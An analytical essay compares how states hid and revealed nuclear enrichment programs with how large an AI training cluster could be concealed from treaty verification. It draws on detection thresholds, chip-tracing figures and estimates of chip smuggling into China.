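Another test of the exposure claim is whether intelligence agencies' estimates improve as programs grow. Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, compared American, British, West German and East German estimates of other countries' nuclear programs during the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time and the continental European ones about half the time. Errors were usually underestimates, which had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

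He also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs. They were typically also worse for programs that relied heavily on imports, which he calls counterintuitive because cross-border supply chains should be easier to follow.

Both findings seem to contradict the exposure claim, but Bollfrass measured how well analysts judged a program's progress and aims, not whether they knew it existed. A larger program may be easier to notice but harder to understand, as Kangson was. Bollfrass also found that estimates were more accurate for countries under stricter IAEA inspection. He thinks that inspectors, even at open sites, make secret work much harder to hide.

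### Argentina and Brazil announce early

In 1983 Argentina revealed a uranium enrichment plant, roughly as North Korea did in 2010. On November 18 Carlos Castro Madero, the retired admiral who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, announced that the country had enriched uranium in a pilot plant near Bariloche, about 1,000 miles southwest of Buenos Aires. Two weeks later the CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) reported that nothing had previously indicated that Argentina was seriously considering such a plant. The agency's analysts did not know how Argentina had acquired the technology. According to the Wilson Center, an American estimate of September 1982 had listed enrichment among Argentina's ambitions, so the United States knew of the aim but apparently not of the plant.

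Argentina kept its enrichment work secret for five years even though it used gaseous diffusion, a much bulkier method than centrifuges. The site, Pilcaniyeu, was remote, which must have helped. A University of Chicago dissertation by Dunlap includes a figure of a sheep-shearing shed there from before the enrichment work.

Castro Madero called the pilot plant the "first module" of a larger plant, which was already in an advanced stage of construction and would make about 500 kg of uranium a year enriched to 20%. By the separative work formula, that takes about 19,000 SWU with tails at 0.3%, which is consistent with the planned capacity of 15,000 to 20,000 SWU a year given in the CIA's *Argentina* (1985). A plant of that size could enrich enough uranium for three or four bombs a year.

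Like Pakistan and Iran, Argentina therefore had a small plant working and a large one under construction when the world found out. Unlike them, it made the announcement itself, without having been publicly exposed. Parts of the CIA's released memo are blacked out, so American officials may have had hints that remain secret. But analysts who knew about the plant are unlikely to have written that they had seen no sign of it.

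CIA analysts attributed the timing of the announcement to politics rather than to the plant's growth. Argentina's military government was about to hand over power to Raúl Alfonsín, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons research and whose advisers wanted to give nuclear energy a lower priority. The analysts believed that senior nuclear officials wanted to persuade the new government to keep funding their program. The news apparently surprised Alfonsín's side, but the government of Brazil, Argentina's rival, had received advance notice and publicly congratulated the Argentines.

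Castro Madero said Argentina built the plant to make up for the enriched uranium that the United States had stopped supplying for Argentina's research reactors in 1978, because Argentina refused inspection of all its nuclear activities. Six days after the announcement, Argentina showed the pilot plant to Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, but it did not open the plant to regular inspection. Like Pakistan, Argentina had not joined the NPT, so it was not required to. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Argentina had no program to develop or test nuclear explosives.

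The *nl_1.2_df* entry for Pilcaniyeu lists a covert military plant of pilot size that ran from 1987 to 1994. The "pilot" label is misleading, because the project was meant to have several times the capacity needed for one bomb a year. Machine counts can also mislead about capacity. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Urenco's output per centrifuge rose from 1 SWU a year or less to nearly 100 by 2004. About fifty of the best machines would have matched the output of more than 5,000 of Iran's first model.

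Brazil announced its enrichment program in September 1987. Carnegie Endowment (2004) describes a secret military effort, begun under military rule, in which the navy, air force and army each pursued a different way to make bomb material without inspectors. The program allegedly included a 300-meter shaft for nuclear tests at a base in the Amazon. The navy worked on centrifuges with a civilian institute, building the first in 1981 and reaching nine by 1984, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Even at 4 SWU a year each, the figure for North Korea's machines, nine centrifuges would need more than 130 years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

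American intelligence already knew a good deal about the program. A year before the announcement, the CIA's *President Sarney and Brazil's Nuclear Policy* (1986) described the work of all three armed services, including the navy's plan for a nuclear submarine. Brazil sent an ambassador to tell Alfonsín that it had mastered enrichment. One source cited by the Wilson Center argues that President José Sarney's announcement was a bluff and that Brazil's only enriched uranium had come from China. Sarney had little need to bluff if NTI is right that the experimental plant was working by 1984.

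Brazil fits the size claim, but it had no large plant to hide when it made the announcement, so its case doesn't show whether one would have stayed secret. It later expanded in the open. Fuhrmann and Tkach include Brazil among the states with commercial-scale plants, and an inspectorate it set up with Argentina covers all non-military nuclear plants in both countries.

### Iraq and Syria hide something large

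Iraq is the strongest evidence against the size claim. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation*, a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, notes that every enrichment technique used so far has involved complex and expensive facilities. Iraq hid one of the most cumbersome, electromagnetic separation. In this technique, a machine turns uranium into a beam of charged particles, which a large magnet bends. Uranium-235 is lighter, so it follows a slightly tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. Each machine produces very little, so a plant needs many huge magnets and a lot of electricity.

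Iraq built a plant of this kind at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was building a near-copy at Sharqat, farther north. Tarmiya was partly running when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had been visiting its declared sites. Yet foreign governments did not understand what the two sites were until after the war, when the ceasefire required Iraq to accept far more intrusive inspections. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks hauling away the magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program the next month.

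Analysts had little reason to look for this method. The United States had used it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, then switched to diffusion to enrich uranium for bombs. The magnets and power supplies didn't look like centrifuge parts, so Iraq's orders didn't reveal its program the way Pakistan's had. Iraq also had a strong motive to hide the work, since Israel had bombed the reactor Iraq built openly in 1981.

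Iraq's plants were of industrial size, and they were exposed because Iraq lost a war. Nobody knows how much longer they would have stayed hidden if it had not invaded Kuwait. This evidence against the size claim has two limits. Tarmiya had made only small amounts of enriched uranium, none of it close to weapons grade. Iraq also hid its sites from a weaker inspection system than today's, before commercial satellites could take detailed pictures.

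In a more recent case, Syria built a reactor of North Korean design in the desert, at a time when commercial satellites could have photographed the site. From outside, it looked like a plain, boxy building. Israeli jets destroyed it in September 2007, when the reactor was nearly finished. Narang told MIT that President Bashar al-Assad "came within weeks of the finish line" and that nobody had expected Syria to hide such a reactor above ground. Braun and Chyba estimate that North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon makes enough plutonium for about one weapon a year, and Syria's may have been similar.

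Syria hid a facility roughly large enough to make material for bombs until it was almost complete. That counts against the size claim, though reactors differ from centrifuge plants because a reactor can't operate until most of it is built, while an enrichment program can start with ten machines and add cascades for years. A state that chooses plutonium therefore can't stay small while it learns, at least not with the reactor itself. Israel also found the site and bombed it before Syria could run it. Baker notes that the IAEA concluded only several years after the bombing that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

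### South Africa and Libya never needed the next step, or never reached it

South Africa built a small arsenal without a large plant. In 1970 its prime minister, John Vorster, told parliament that the country had developed its own enrichment process and was building a pilot plant. The plant was public, but South Africa hid the weapons-grade uranium it made there. It built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. When it disclosed the bombs in 1993, the world was largely surprised.

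American officials had suspected that South Africa had a weapons program, and its foreign minister, Pik Botha, had told them in 1981 that its nuclear "capacities" were expanding. But they had little concrete information. Narang calls South Africa "every hider's inspiration" and the only country to have built a bomb in secret this way. He attributes its success to its skill at concealment and its location in the Southern Hemisphere, where American intelligence did not have a good view.

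South Africa's plant and the one at Natanz in 2003 were both called pilot plants, but South Africa's had considerably more capacity. It used a different process and was small only by commercial standards. Six bombs with 25 kg of highly enriched uranium each would take about 29,000 SWU, and South Africa's simple design used more than 25 kg. A pilot plant of 1,000 early Iranian centrifuges would need over 30 years to do that much work.

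South Africa acknowledged its plant for as long as it operated. The plant had no inspectors during those years, and a government that admits to having a plant can still lie about what it produces. Whether South Africa counts as a hidden or an open program depends on whether one is classifying its bombs or its plant. Under either classification, it gives little support to the size claim, which is about plants.

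Outsiders discovered Libya's nuclear program before Libya had installed most of its equipment. It had ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges from the Khan network but had run only a few test machines. Bollfrass credits intelligence on the network with exposing what he calls Libya's "mail-order nuclear program". In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Libya agreed to give up the program that December.

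As with Kahuta, orders for a large plant exposed Libya's program when it had barely started. Libya was more vulnerable than Pakistan had been because it depended on a single supplier whose other customers and middlemen were already being watched. An outsider who infiltrates such a network can expose every buyer at once, however few machines each one has.

Inspectors have discovered even smaller programs. The Additional Protocol helped them identify past undeclared research in South Korea and Egypt, which Baker describes as small-scale and unconnected to any pursuit of the bomb. Both cases fit the size claim as a description, but they show that a program can be discovered without growing.

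### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build the first atomic bombs, ran the largest secret enrichment program of the war. It had electromagnetic and diffusion plants at Oak Ridge, and the project as a whole employed more than 100,000 people. The public learned of it when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Germany and Japan had no satellites and little means of looking inside the United States, an advantage a government today could not count on. The Soviet Union did learn details of bomb design and enrichment, but it got them from spies in the project, not by detecting the plants.

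### Ten programs compared

Governments revealed five of the ten programs in the table below, and outsiders exposed the other five. The dates are when the public learned of each program. Size plausibly explains the exposure of Pakistan and Libya, whose orders for thousands of machines drew attention, and perhaps of Iran, which was building its largest halls when the dissidents named the site. It does not explain the exposure of Iraq or Syria. Three of the governments that revealed their own programs (Argentina, Brazil and North Korea) had a small or medium-sized plant at the time and later expanded, or tried to.

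| State | Size when exposed or announced | Who disclosed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945 | Several very large plants, all in production | Its own government, after using a bomb | More plants, some of them secret at first |
| Pakistan, 1979 | A few trial machines, with buildings going up for thousands | The press, then the American government | Thousands of centrifuges, no inspectors, bomb tests in 1998 |
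| Argentina, 1983 | A working pilot plant, with a much larger one under construction | The outgoing military government | A plant that ran from 1987 to 1994, later a joint inspectorate with Brazil |
| Brazil, 1987 | A laboratory that had nine centrifuges in 1984 | Its president | A commercial-scale plant in the open, and the joint inspectorate |
| Iraq, 1991 | One industrial plant partly running, another under construction | Inspectors, after a lost war | Inspectors dismantled the program, and governments strengthened the IAEA's rules |
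| South Africa, 1993 | A publicly known pilot plant and six secret bombs | Its own government | Nothing left to dismantle, since it had already destroyed the bombs |
| Iran, 2002 | Just over 100 centrifuge casings by early 2003, with halls for 50,000 machines under construction | An exile group | Inspections, then more than 18,000 centrifuges by 2013 |
| Libya, 2003 | A few test machines, with parts for thousands on order | American and British intelligence | Libya gave up the program and its equipment |
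| Syria, 2007 | One reactor, weeks from completion | Israel, by bombing it | An IAEA finding several years later that it was "very likely" a reactor |
| North Korea, 2010 | About 2,000 centrifuges | Its own government, to invited visitors | An estimated 12,000 or more centrifuges, no inspectors |

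## Why do states bring hidden programs into the open?

Half of those ten governments revealed their programs themselves, so getting caught can't be the whole story. Five explanations compete.

The simplest explanation is that a growing plant becomes too big to hide. If so, programs should surface once they reach a certain size, and no large plant should stay secret for long. Alternatively, outsiders may find plants of any size, through a supplier, a spy or an exile. Programs would then surface at every stage, usually while the state was still denying them.

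The remaining explanations are versions of the choice claim. A state may open a plant because a civilian purpose gives it legal cover to expand. In that case, it should open the plants that could make reactor fuel before expanding them, and keep hiding the rest. A state may also open its program because a powerful patron shields it from punishment, in which case secrecy should ease once that protection begins. Or it may want foreigners to see what it can do, because a visible program brings bargaining power or deters attack. It would then choose when to reveal the program, show something impressive and probably ask for something in return.

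All of these can be true of one country at different times, and whatever ended a plant's secrecy may have little to do with what let the plant grow afterward.

### An insider on the secrecy at Natanz

Hassan Rouhani, who took charge of Iran's nuclear negotiations in 2003 and became president ten years later, explained the nuclear program's secrecy in a speech to senior officials. A Tehran journal printed the speech as *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani, 2005). One listener thought Iran should have done all its nuclear work in secret. Rouhani replied that this had been the intention, but "the spies exposed it".

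In the same answer he said that Iran had wanted secrecy only "for a while", since everyone knew the program would come out eventually. His main reason for the secrecy was that Western governments would have pressed sellers to refuse Iran the materials it needed. He now thought secrecy had been a mistake, and that Iran would have had far less trouble if it had announced Natanz from the start.

Together, these remarks describe a planned delay. Rouhani also explained what Iran had been waiting for. He said the world had not wanted Pakistan to have the bomb or Brazil to make its own reactor fuel, but started to work with both countries once they had succeeded. Iran had not yet done either. Rouhani was answering a critic, so he had a reason to blame spies. But he had no obvious reason to invent a plan to hide Natanz, because admitting to one undercut Iran's official defense that its report on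 the plant was not yet due.

Rouhani also described how the IAEA had learned of Iran's older experiments, through evidence unrelated to the size of any plant. The agency had obtained a student's dissertation about one secret test and a journal article about another project, and China and Russia had reported their own dealings with Iran. Iran's leaders feared that either a full or an incomplete confession would send their case to the UN Security Council. Britain, France and Germany promised to resist a referral, and Iran made its report. Rouhani said the leaders had already decided to report even without a deal, but they made that choice only when they had little left to hide.

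### Narang's four strategies

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) sorted the ways states pursue nuclear weapons into four strategies, whereas most scholars had asked why states want them. A hedger gathers the means to build a bomb but holds off building one. A sprinter builds one as fast as it can without much fear of interference. A state in sheltered pursuit builds one under a great power's protection, and a hider tries to finish before anyone finds out.

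Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, predicts a state's strategy from a series of questions, which Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out in order:

1. Does the state face an acute security threat? If not, it hedges by keeping its technical options open, as Argentina and Brazil did.
2. Does a great power formally guarantee its security? If so, it hedges against losing the guarantee, as Japan and West Germany did.
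3. Is there a political consensus at home for getting the bomb? If not, it stops just short, as Sweden and Switzerland did.
4. Is it too strong for others to stop by force or economic pressure? If so, it sprints, like the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India.
5. Does a major power find it useful enough to overlook the program? If so, it builds under shelter, like Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. If not, it hides.

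Hiding a nuclear weapons program rarely works. In a review of the book *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer (2024) reports that ten states tried to build the bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded. Narang told MIT that leaders try anyway because they often expect to lose the program if caught, but not their hold on power. The count may understate how often hiding works, since South Africa's success is known only because it confessed. The count also doesn't show that programs are caught because of their size. Libya had run a few test machines when it was caught, while Iraq had an industrial plant.

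A patron's protection better explains why programs expand than why they become open. Narang holds that the United States protected Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Kahuta had become public eight months earlier, so the protection let an already exposed plant expand. China's tolerance helped North Korea build nuclear weapons by 2006, yet North Korea kept denying that it enriched uranium until 2009. Switzer adds that Israel, Pakistan and North Korea each took advantage of a moment when a stronger partner was distracted or had conflicting aims, so protection may depend more on timing than on a settled alliance.

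Switzer also finds the theory partly circular. Its first question is whether a state faces a threat, but states usually decide to seek the bomb because they feel threatened. He thinks a state's belief in its protector matters more than a signed treaty. According to MIT, the theory classifies more than 85% of the historical cases correctly, but Shaw notes that Narang studied only states that had explored getting the bomb.

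### When would an observer attack?

Fear of attack is a strong reason to hide, and its strength changes as a program advances. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when one state, the observer, would attack another, the developer, to prevent it from building a bomb. In each round, the observer either attacks or offers a division of whatever they are disputing, which is worth 1 in total. If the developer refuses the offer, they go to war. If it accepts, it decides whether to work on the bomb.

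The bomb program has two stages. A developer that keeps working masters the first stage with probability ε per round, and after that gets the bomb with probability λ per round. At the start of each round, the observer learns the true stage with probability σ and otherwise learns nothing.

Suppose that the observer knows the developer has reached the second stage. Let p be the observer's chance of winning a war now and pN its chance once the developer has the bomb. Let cA and cB be the observer's and the developer's costs of war per round, and δ the weight that both give to the next round relative to the present one. In the article's online appendix, Bas and Coe derive a condition for war that can be rearranged as

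[δλ / (1 − δ)] × (p − pN − cA − cB) > 1 − p + cA

The left side is the bargaining power that the observer would lose to a nuclear-armed developer, minus the costs that peace would save, weighted by the chance that the bomb arrives next (λ) and by how much the future matters (δ). The right side is the most that the observer gives up by fighting now, which is the difference between having everything in dispute for one more round and the p − cA that war brings. If p = 0.9, pN = 0.5, each side's cost is 0.03 and δ = 0.95, the observer attacks when λ is above about 2% and tolerates the program when it is lower.

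The observer usually has to guess the stage, and it grows more suspicious the longer it goes without news. If ε is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, it puts the chance that the developer has reached the second stage at 28% after one round without news, 60% after three and 94% after ten. News that the program is still at the first stage resets this estimate to zero. If no deal is possible, the developer always keeps working, and the observer attacks once it sees the second stage or has gone too many rounds without news. Some of these attacks are mistakes because the program is still at the first stage.

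The historical evidence fits the main idea, which Bas and Coe tested on 219 cases, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. Preventive attack followed in about 6% of cases when intelligence estimates put the bomb less than four years away, and in 1.9% when they put it further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the bomb seemed near. Attacks are rare, so both percentages depend on few events.

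The developer in this model cannot choose to reveal its program, because news reaches the observer by chance. But the model still suggests when a real government would want to reveal one. A government with a rudimentary program can gain time by proving how little progress it has made. If it is close to a bomb, the same openness makes an attack more likely. Once it has the bomb, it benefits from letting others know, because they then have to offer it more. Secrecy should therefore matter most when the state is close to a bomb but cannot yet deter an attack.

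North Korea fits Bas and Coe's model well, since it already had plutonium bombs when it showed Siegfried Hecker its centrifuges. Pakistan and Iran were exposed at more dangerous times. Bas and Coe infer that in 1979 Israel, using American intelligence, thought Pakistan was close to success. They report that American and Israeli estimates put Iran within four years of a bomb from 2003 until early 2005, when the United States apparently pushed its own estimate to 2010 or later. The model explains less about Argentina and Brazil, because probably no one would have thought their programs worth attacking.

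Better monitoring can also help the developer. An observer who keeps seeing that a program is at an early stage keeps postponing an attack, and the developer may finish in the meantime. This gives a state a reason to open a small plant to monitoring. Rouhani described something similar in excerpts published in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*. He said Iran agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems, and that the calm after the talks let it finish its conversion plant at Isfahan.

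### What openness can buy

A state can expand an open enrichment plant by claiming a civilian purpose. In August 2005 Iran argued at an emergency IAEA meeting that, as "the chief target of denials", it had to expand its own fuel production, and that it had to start at once to meet its needs in five to ten years, according to FAS's *Iran's Statement at IAEA Emergency Meeting*. Iran's goal of 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power dates to 1974, according to an official Iranian history published by the IAEA. At 100,000 SWU a year for each large reactor, that would take about 2.3 million SWU a year, roughly fifty times what the industrial halls at Natanz could have produced with Iran's first centrifuges. Such a goal could justify almost any expansion. But Iran could have made this argument from the start and still hid Natanz, so having a civilian justification was not enough to persuade it to be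 open.

Openness may also earn goodwill, at least for small plants. Mattiacci and colleagues studied states that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium, an ability that 31 states have had at some time. They used event data (records of individual diplomatic acts, usually coded from news reports) and separated open facilities from secret ones and laboratories from more advanced pilot plants. Open laboratories were linked to American overtures, but the relationship was reversed for states that made a concerted effort to hide their facilities, whether laboratories or pilot plants.

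Mattiacci and colleagues argue that an ambiguous program gives the United States a reason to court the state that runs it. A state choosing between an open laboratory and a secret one might conclude that openness is the better choice. But the United States cannot react to a plant it does not know about, so either its intelligence services had found many of the secret plants, or the states that hid them were already on bad terms with Washington, in which case opening the laboratory might not have helped.

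A state may reveal a nuclear program to gain leverage. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) starts from a 1975 American intelligence estimate that several allies had tried to win concessions by hinting that they might build a bomb. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted military help and defense commitments, and Japan wanted Okinawa back. For such a threat to work, the other side must also believe that the state will hold back if it gets what it wants. Volpe argues that a state is in the strongest bargaining position when it first becomes able to make bomb material. After that, the threat grows, but the promise of restraint becomes harder to believe.

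In later work, Bas and Coe reach a somewhat different conclusion. They find that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success, and that the late deals have to be more generous. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one. This fits the experience of Iran, which European governments wanted to abandon fuel production in 2003. By 2015 it had a far larger program and won the right to keep enriching uranium within limits. Pakistan likewise turned down the American offer of 1979, and within a few years it had both American aid and a large program.

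Neither theory fully explains why a state would go public. Leverage requires only that the target government know about the program, and a state can tell that government privately. Iran found its leverage after it was caught doing secret work. Volpe quotes a former spokesman for Iran's negotiators on how the exposure led them to seek "maximum concessions" in return for cooperation.

Suspicion that a state has a bomb can also deter attack, even if the state discloses nothing. According to War on the Rocks, the CIA estimated an even chance in the early 1990s that North Korea already had one or two bombs, which may have influenced American officials considering military action in 1994. Openness does not guarantee safety, since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's declared plants in 2025. Levite and Dalton write that after the 2026 war, some states might conclude that being close to a bomb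 is not enough and that they need one, while others might decide that getting close is too risky.

### Found out, or chose to tell?

The table below shows how well each explanation fits nine programs. "Yes" means the explanation accounts well for the end of secrecy, and "later" means it matters only for what happened afterward. These scores are judgments. The United States is not included because it revealed its program by using the bomb.

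| Program | Too big to hide | Found by outsiders | Civilian cover | Patron | Leverage or deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1979 | Partly | Yes | Later | Later | Later |
| Argentina, 1983 | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Brazil, 1987 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Iraq, 1991 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| South Africa, 1993 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Iran, 2002 | Partly | Yes | Later | No | Later |
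| Libya, 2003 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| North Korea, 2010 | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Discovery by outsiders is the best single explanation for why states reveal hidden programs, and a program's size is at most a contributing cause. Argentina and South Africa fit none of the five explanations well. Argentina's nuclear officials seem to have revealed their program to protect their budget from an incoming government, and South Africa disclosed its bombs after it had dismantled them.

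Pakistan, Iran and Argentina all decided to expand their programs while they were still secret, and North Korea finished its first centrifuge hall before showing it to anyone. So openness did not cause the decision to grow in any of these countries, though it may have made growth easier or harder. The order of events is easy to misread from centrifuge counts, which are low before a program becomes public and high afterward.

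Rouhani's point about suppliers may explain part of this timing. A state gains most from secrecy while it is still buying parts that foreign governments could block. Once it can make its own, exposure does it less harm. Iran had learned to make every centrifuge component before it built Natanz. But Hecker believed North Korea still depended on imported materials when it showed him its plant, so self-sufficiency can't be a requirement for revealing a program.

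Argentina and North Korea, and probably Brazil, revealed their programs more by choice than because they had been found out. Pakistan and Iran were found out first and then chose how much to disclose. Pakistan admitted to enriching uranium but kept inspectors out, and Iran declared Natanz but went on to build Fordow in secret.

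## How large an AI cluster could be hidden?

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialized chips, wired together and running for weeks or months. To keep a training run secret, a developer would have to hide the chips, the building that holds them, the electricity they use and the people who know what the chips are for. Researchers measure a cluster's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Some newer chips count as two or more.

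How hard it is to hide a cluster depends on who is looking. A domestic regulator may have legal powers to demand purchase records and electricity bills and to inspect buildings. A treaty partner has no such powers on foreign soil unless the agreement grants them, and the foreign government may itself be hiding the cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that satellites can watch a country without its permission, while aircraft need access to its airspace and anyone studying power use needs the help of its electricity companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a host government's failure to report a violation as a sign that it may be complicit, because it should notice violations on its territory before foreigners do.

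### What a data center shows from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten studied agreements that require monitoring of every cluster above a set threshold of computing. The parties would have to stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, track newly made chips, and find existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor or track known chips one at a time, but they can find a hidden site only if it looks different from its neighbors, and small sites don't. If the parties tracked all new chips, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began.

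They conclude that when nobody tries to hide a site, outsiders can mostly detect it down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW). Smaller clusters are much harder to detect, mainly because they can use the same cooling as ordinary businesses. A cluster of 10,000 fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Such towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

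| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary sites with similar equipment or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

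The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to pick out data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the smallest data center the program can detect could be well below 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on this single analysis. It shows that outsiders can find 10 MW sites, but not how small a site they could find, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But searching a whole country is harder than testing a sample. If a search covered a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to check 10,000 false leads to find perhaps one hidden cluster.

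Other methods could narrow the list. Electricity companies can see a steady 10 MW load, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of at least that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some using up to 500 MW. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellites could look for heat, because a data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, but they doubt that satellites could tell an AI data center from any other kind.

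The best public map of AI data centers relies partly on information that a secret project would not publish. The research group Epoch AI builds it from satellite images, building permits and company documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the group estimated that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running at Colossus 2, a Memphis data center that belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch's analysts could see that the gas turbines looked connected, but they also used Musk's tweets. The public record is often incomplete even for sites that nobody is hiding, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check.

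Some proposed agreements would regulate clusters far smaller than satellites can reliably find. An H100 performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would require licenses for clusters starting at about 100 H100s and forbid those above 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s. Another would require licenses starting at about 1,000 H100s and forbid clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A third would monitor clusters starting at 16 H100s. A regulator might enforce limits that low through sales records and licensing, but a treaty partner could not enforce them by satellite.

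### Ten megawatts and a bomb-sized centrifuge plant

A bomb-sized centrifuge plant uses 27 kilowatts with efficient machines and 130 kilowatts with inefficient ones. A 10 MW cluster uses about 370 times as much power as the efficient plant and about 75 times as much as the inefficient one. Such a plant uses about as much power as 27 to 130 H100s, which puts it around the bottom row of the table, where a site has no distinctive signs from outside.

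A 10-megawatt AI cluster in a 2,000-square-meter building would give off 5,000 watts of heat per square meter, about 30 times the figure for a typical centrifuge plant and half the figure for a gaseous diffusion plant. In heat output, a large AI cluster is therefore closer to the old diffusion plants than to the centrifuge plants that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea hid. Secret uranium enrichment would have been harder if every method had given off this much heat.

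States would still have hidden some enrichment plants, as Argentina did with gaseous diffusion and Iraq with electromagnetic separation. Both did so before commercial satellites could take detailed pictures, but Syria hid its reactor after they could.

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is much less reassuring when they allow for deliberate hiding. They write that nobody could be fully confident in ruling out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They give no measurements for this range and say the question needs more research. In their table of methods, they rate even satellites as only partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000.

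The satellite limit, measured in H100-equivalents, will also rise every year as chips improve, even if satellites and software get no worse. How visible a site's cooling and power are depends on its megawatts, and each new generation of chips does more computing per megawatt. A 10 MW site full of newer chips already holds more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Counting the chips

A treaty partner could also try to estimate how many chips are missing. This is easier for AI than for enrichment, because few companies can make the parts. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

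Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

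The bound is weaker if the hider is a government, because a state could order a company to hand over chips whose ownership nobody had questioned. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is, and Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. A million chips is therefore a reasonable ceiling for a secret buyer, but a treaty partner would also need to confirm that the known chips were where their owners said.

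China also makes some of its own chips, which leave no foreign sales record, but the quantities are small so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the Chinese company Huawei's AI computing output in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought in large numbers of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

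Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two alleged schemes make up nine-tenths of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for errors in these claims and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had been detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

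The other estimate comes from multiplying the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one probably sold. Assuming 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, gives about 700,000 chips over the two years. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rely on press reports, and the totals depend largely on guesses about what reporters missed.

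According to Epoch AI, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reported that American authorities have also hidden trackers in shipments of AI chips to see whether they ended up in China.

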